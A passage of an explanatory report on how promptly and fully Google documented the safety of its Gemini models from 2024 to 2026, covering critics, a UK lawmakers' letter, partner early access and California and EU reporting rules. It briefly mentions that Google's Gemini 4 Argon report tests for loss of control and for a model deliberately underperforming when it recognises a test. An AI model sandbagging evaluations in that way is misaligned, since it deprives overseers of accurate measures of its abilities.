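After the 2.5 Pro card came out in mid-April and drew further complaints, a spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had reneged on its commitments. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report no argument from Google to support this, only that a fuller report would follow "once per model family". They quote a thread on X in which Bankston suggested that the card was thin and late either because Google had released the model before it finished testing, or because it now held back results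 until a model was open to everyone.

Neither explanation fits 2.0 Flash very well, since Google said it had tested that model before release, and it opened the model to every user of the app at once. A simpler explanation is that Google treated documentation as something to catch up on later, but it has never said so.

Another critic, Thomas Woodside, quoted in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), said that Google's last report on dangerous-capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February. This is true of full reports, none of which had covered Gemini 2.0. But it leaves out the hacking results for 2.0 Flash, which Google researchers had published in a paper a month earlier.

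### Should experimental models be exempt?

Doshi's defence has some merit. Experimental models change quickly. Google replaced the first Flash Thinking after 33 days, so a long report on the December version would soon have been out of date. Releasing in stages can also be a safety measure. In its February report, Google called a gradual approach "a critical risk mitigation" and said it usually releases to staff first, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users, such as Gemini Advanced subscribers. If every step required a full report, a company might take fewer steps and find its mistakes later, with more people exposed to them. In early January, when Flash Thinking was available only in AI Studio and the API, Lee could reasonably tell his readers that "experimental" meant a preview for developers rather than a commercial product.

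That description stopped being accurate on 5 February, when Google made the model free to all Gemini app users. The danger from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it. Someone seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack doesn't need a stable version or a notice period, and the disclaimer about production use is aimed at software developers. 2.0 Flash had skipped the stage of release to a small share of users, at least for text. Google's example of caution in its report was the phased release of the model's more complex outputs, such as images.

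The point about rapid change is also weaker than it looks. A model card is short, and a date and version number can show which model it describes. Google could evidently document an unfinished model, as it did with 2.5 Pro. An exemption with no time limit can easily become permanent, as it did for Flash Thinking and 2.0 Pro.

A rule based on who can use a model would keep most of what is good in Google's approach. Trials with staff and invited testers would need no public document. Once anyone could use a model, Google would have to publish at least a short model card with the main safety results, but the long technical report could wait for the stable version. Under that rule, 2.0 Flash would have needed a card on 11 December 2024 and Flash Thinking by 5 February 2025. The rule is harder to apply to Flash Thinking's December release, because AI Studio was open to the public but meant for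 developers.

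## Did Google stop releasing models before documenting them?

Google has largely stopped doing this for models open to the general public. Since August 2025, the cards for its main Gemini models have usually had the same date as the release. However, Google gave two Gemini 4 models to selected cybersecurity teams 13 days before opening them to everyone, and it is unclear whether either had a card during that time. Some of the cards published on time also have little detail and refer readers to an older model's card for limitations. Laws in California and the EU now cover many early releases, whatever the developer calls them.

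### The 2.5 Pro card

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model without one. The six-page card gave the results of five automated safety tests. It also listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the work done before release, but did not include their results. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

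Bankston, the governance adviser who had criticised the missing report a week earlier, called this "meager documentation" and saw "a race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He wanted to see, for example, what happened when testers tried to get bioweapon instructions from the model. According to Kahn and Nolan, he also worried about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. Versions adapted for a purpose such as coding can behave very differently from the model they are based on, and a single report might not cover them.

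Other companies were cutting back too. Kahn and Nolan noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". But OpenAI published one for o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same day Google's card came out.

In the 9 May version of the model card, Google disclosed important results that were missing from the April version. They showed that 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack risks Google tracks. The model was still below the critical capability level, but Google expected that later models might reach it "in the foreseeable future", and said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. The model that reached the threshold was the version released on 25 March, so people had been using it for up to 45 days before Google told the public.

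The May card also revised the ordinary safety results. Google had improved its tests and warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable. For the same March version of the model, the improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 4.3. The reduction in violations on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, while the reduction on text grew from 3.6 to 7.0. A developer who had relied on the April card when building an image tool would have overestimated the model's safety improvement on images.

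By the summer of 2025, Google's reporting was middling for the industry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared seven developers that July. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) described Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's account for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed and found none for DeepSeek-R1.

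### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The group's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that the release of 2.5 Pro broke commitments to governments and the public.

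The lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment" in line with common usage, so that a model would count as deployed once the public could use it. They also asked for a firm date for publishing safety reports on future models and the names of the government bodies and outside groups that had tested each one.

The definition matters because the Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model. If deployment means general availability, a company can give millions of people access to an experimental model and still say it has not deployed it. Doshi had relied on the same distinction to defend the missing 2.5 Pro card.

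Google answered that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute. It did not define "deployment" or say when it would publish future reports. Its reply addressed only part of the lawmakers' complaint, much of which was about when Google published its results.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) came closer to an answer. It says the company runs its early-warning tests for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". An experimental release to subscribers would naturally count as an external deployment. But the statement is about when Google tests a model, and doesn't commit the company to publishing anything.

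### Cards on release day

Google had begun to publish model cards on time before the letter appeared. On 1 August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer on hard problems, to subscribers of its most expensive plan. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date. Six months earlier, Google had released 2.0 Pro to paying subscribers without a model card.

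The table compares release dates with the card dates in Google DeepMind's index. For most models the index gives the date of the latest update, so a card may have been published earlier than its listed date, but not later. A card last updated on release day therefore cannot have been late.

| Model | First users outside Google | Open to the general public | Date of card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, subscribers | 29 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (first version) |
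| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, subscribers | Subscribers only at launch | 1 August 2025 |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 (probable) | 19 May 2026 (probable) | 19 May 2026 |
| 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected partners | 10 November 2026 | None listed by 5 November 2026 |

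Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example of the change. Google published a model card on the day of the release and a separate report on severe risks the same month. The model had solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as 2.5 Pro had, but this time the public learned of it within two weeks of the release.

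Google also disclosed that it had run its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It found no material change in capability between that version and the final one, so it ran only limited extra tests. This is a sensible way to handle a model that is still changing, and it weakens the case for leaving experimental models undocumented.

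The report doesn't name the outside testers, who judged that the model had "moderate malign misuse potential" for radiological and nuclear harm, on a scale running from minimal to catastrophic. One complaint, posted on the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI safety documents at length, was that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts on release day.

### Early access to Argon and Carbon

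In autumn 2026, Google started giving its strongest models to a small, vetted group first. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Gemini 4 Argon was going to a few cybersecurity partners. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that Google feared hackers would misuse the model and was also giving the US government early access. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, as *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced. The model card has that date, and the full safety report is dated October, so the first partners probably started work before either document was public.

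Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October and opened to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In between, Google offered it only through a scheme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as early access for "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. A version of the index with entries up to 5 November lists no card for Carbon. Google may have had one ready by the public release five days later, or published one elsewhere.

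Early users of Carbon had some figures from Google's launch post, whereas users of the 2.0 models had no such figures at launch. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry on a software listing site, repeats several from the post, including a 0.0% success rate for attackers on an outside firm's test of indirect prompt injection.

These early releases are much easier to defend than those of 2024 and 2025. Google gave access to a few partners it had vetted so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers could use the same model to find them. A public report on Argon's hacking abilities might have undermined that purpose for a couple of weeks. These reasons don't apply to 2.0 Pro, which anyone could use with a paid subscription, or to Flash Thinking, which was free.

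### Punctual but thin

A model card published on time can still contain little information. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, from May 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses instead of listing them. Google had last updated that older card in December 2025. It advertised the new model for "multi-week enterprise processes", in which small faults can build up over time. A business considering the model for such work would have to guess which of the older model's limitations still applied.

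In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* did somewhat better. It mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and uneven knowledge of recent events, and says Google is still working on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash, published three weeks earlier, for acceptable uses and anything further on limitations.

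Cross-references avoid repetition when two models are nearly the same, and Google was by then releasing a new Flash model every few weeks. But Bankston's warning about adapted versions also applies here. Readers can rely on the older card only if the two models behave alike, so the newer card should give some evidence that they do.

Google now documents its flagship models in far more depth than it did in early 2025, but it publishes much less about its cheaper models, which often have the most users. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first 2.5 Pro card. The report covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, resistance to jailbreaks, loss of control, and whether the model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. It concludes that Argon does not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, though some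 parts of that work are becoming automated.

### What the law now requires

When Google released the 2.0 models, it had only voluntary commitments to keep. Since then, California and the EU have introduced rules on safety reports, and neither exempts models labelled experimental.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model of that size or a substantially modified version of an old one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all this. The state's attorney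 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Act also defines deployment, as the UK lawmakers wanted Google to do. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model.

In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Google has signed the code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report by the time they place the model on the European market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they send an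 interim report first. The public has no right to the full report, and signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Suppose Google released 2.0 Pro Experimental today, on the same terms as in February 2025:

1. **Size.** Google has never said how much computation it used to train 2.0 Pro. The model would very probably pass the EU's threshold. California's is ten times higher, and nobody outside the company can be sure about that one.
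2. **Release.** Google gave the model to developers and to paying subscribers. In California, it could argue that it was collecting feedback and that access was therefore "primarily" for evaluation. That would be hard to sustain for the subscribers, who were paying customers. Under the EU Act, a model is on the market once a company first supplies it in the course of business, even free of charge, so the label would make no difference.
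3. **Timing.** If the model was large enough, Google would owe Californians a public report by 5 February. It would probably owe one earlier still, by 17 December, when subscribers got the version called Gemini-exp-1206. The EU's AI Office would be due its report when the model first went on sale in Europe.
4. **Readers.** Californian law would put a summary of the risk results on Google's website. Under the EU code, officials would see the full report and the public might see nothing.

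Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU rules ever applied to the real 2.0 Pro in this way. Google shut the model down on 9 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, and the EU gave models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. SB 53 might not cover a new Flash Thinking at all, because Flash Thinking was a smaller model and the law's threshold is based on computation rather than number of users.

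By the same definition, a hospital or telecoms company that runs Argon or Carbon to find holes in its own systems is using the model, and any evaluation is a side effect. If Google trained the two models with more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would seem to require a public report on the day the first partners got access, 13 days before everyone else did.
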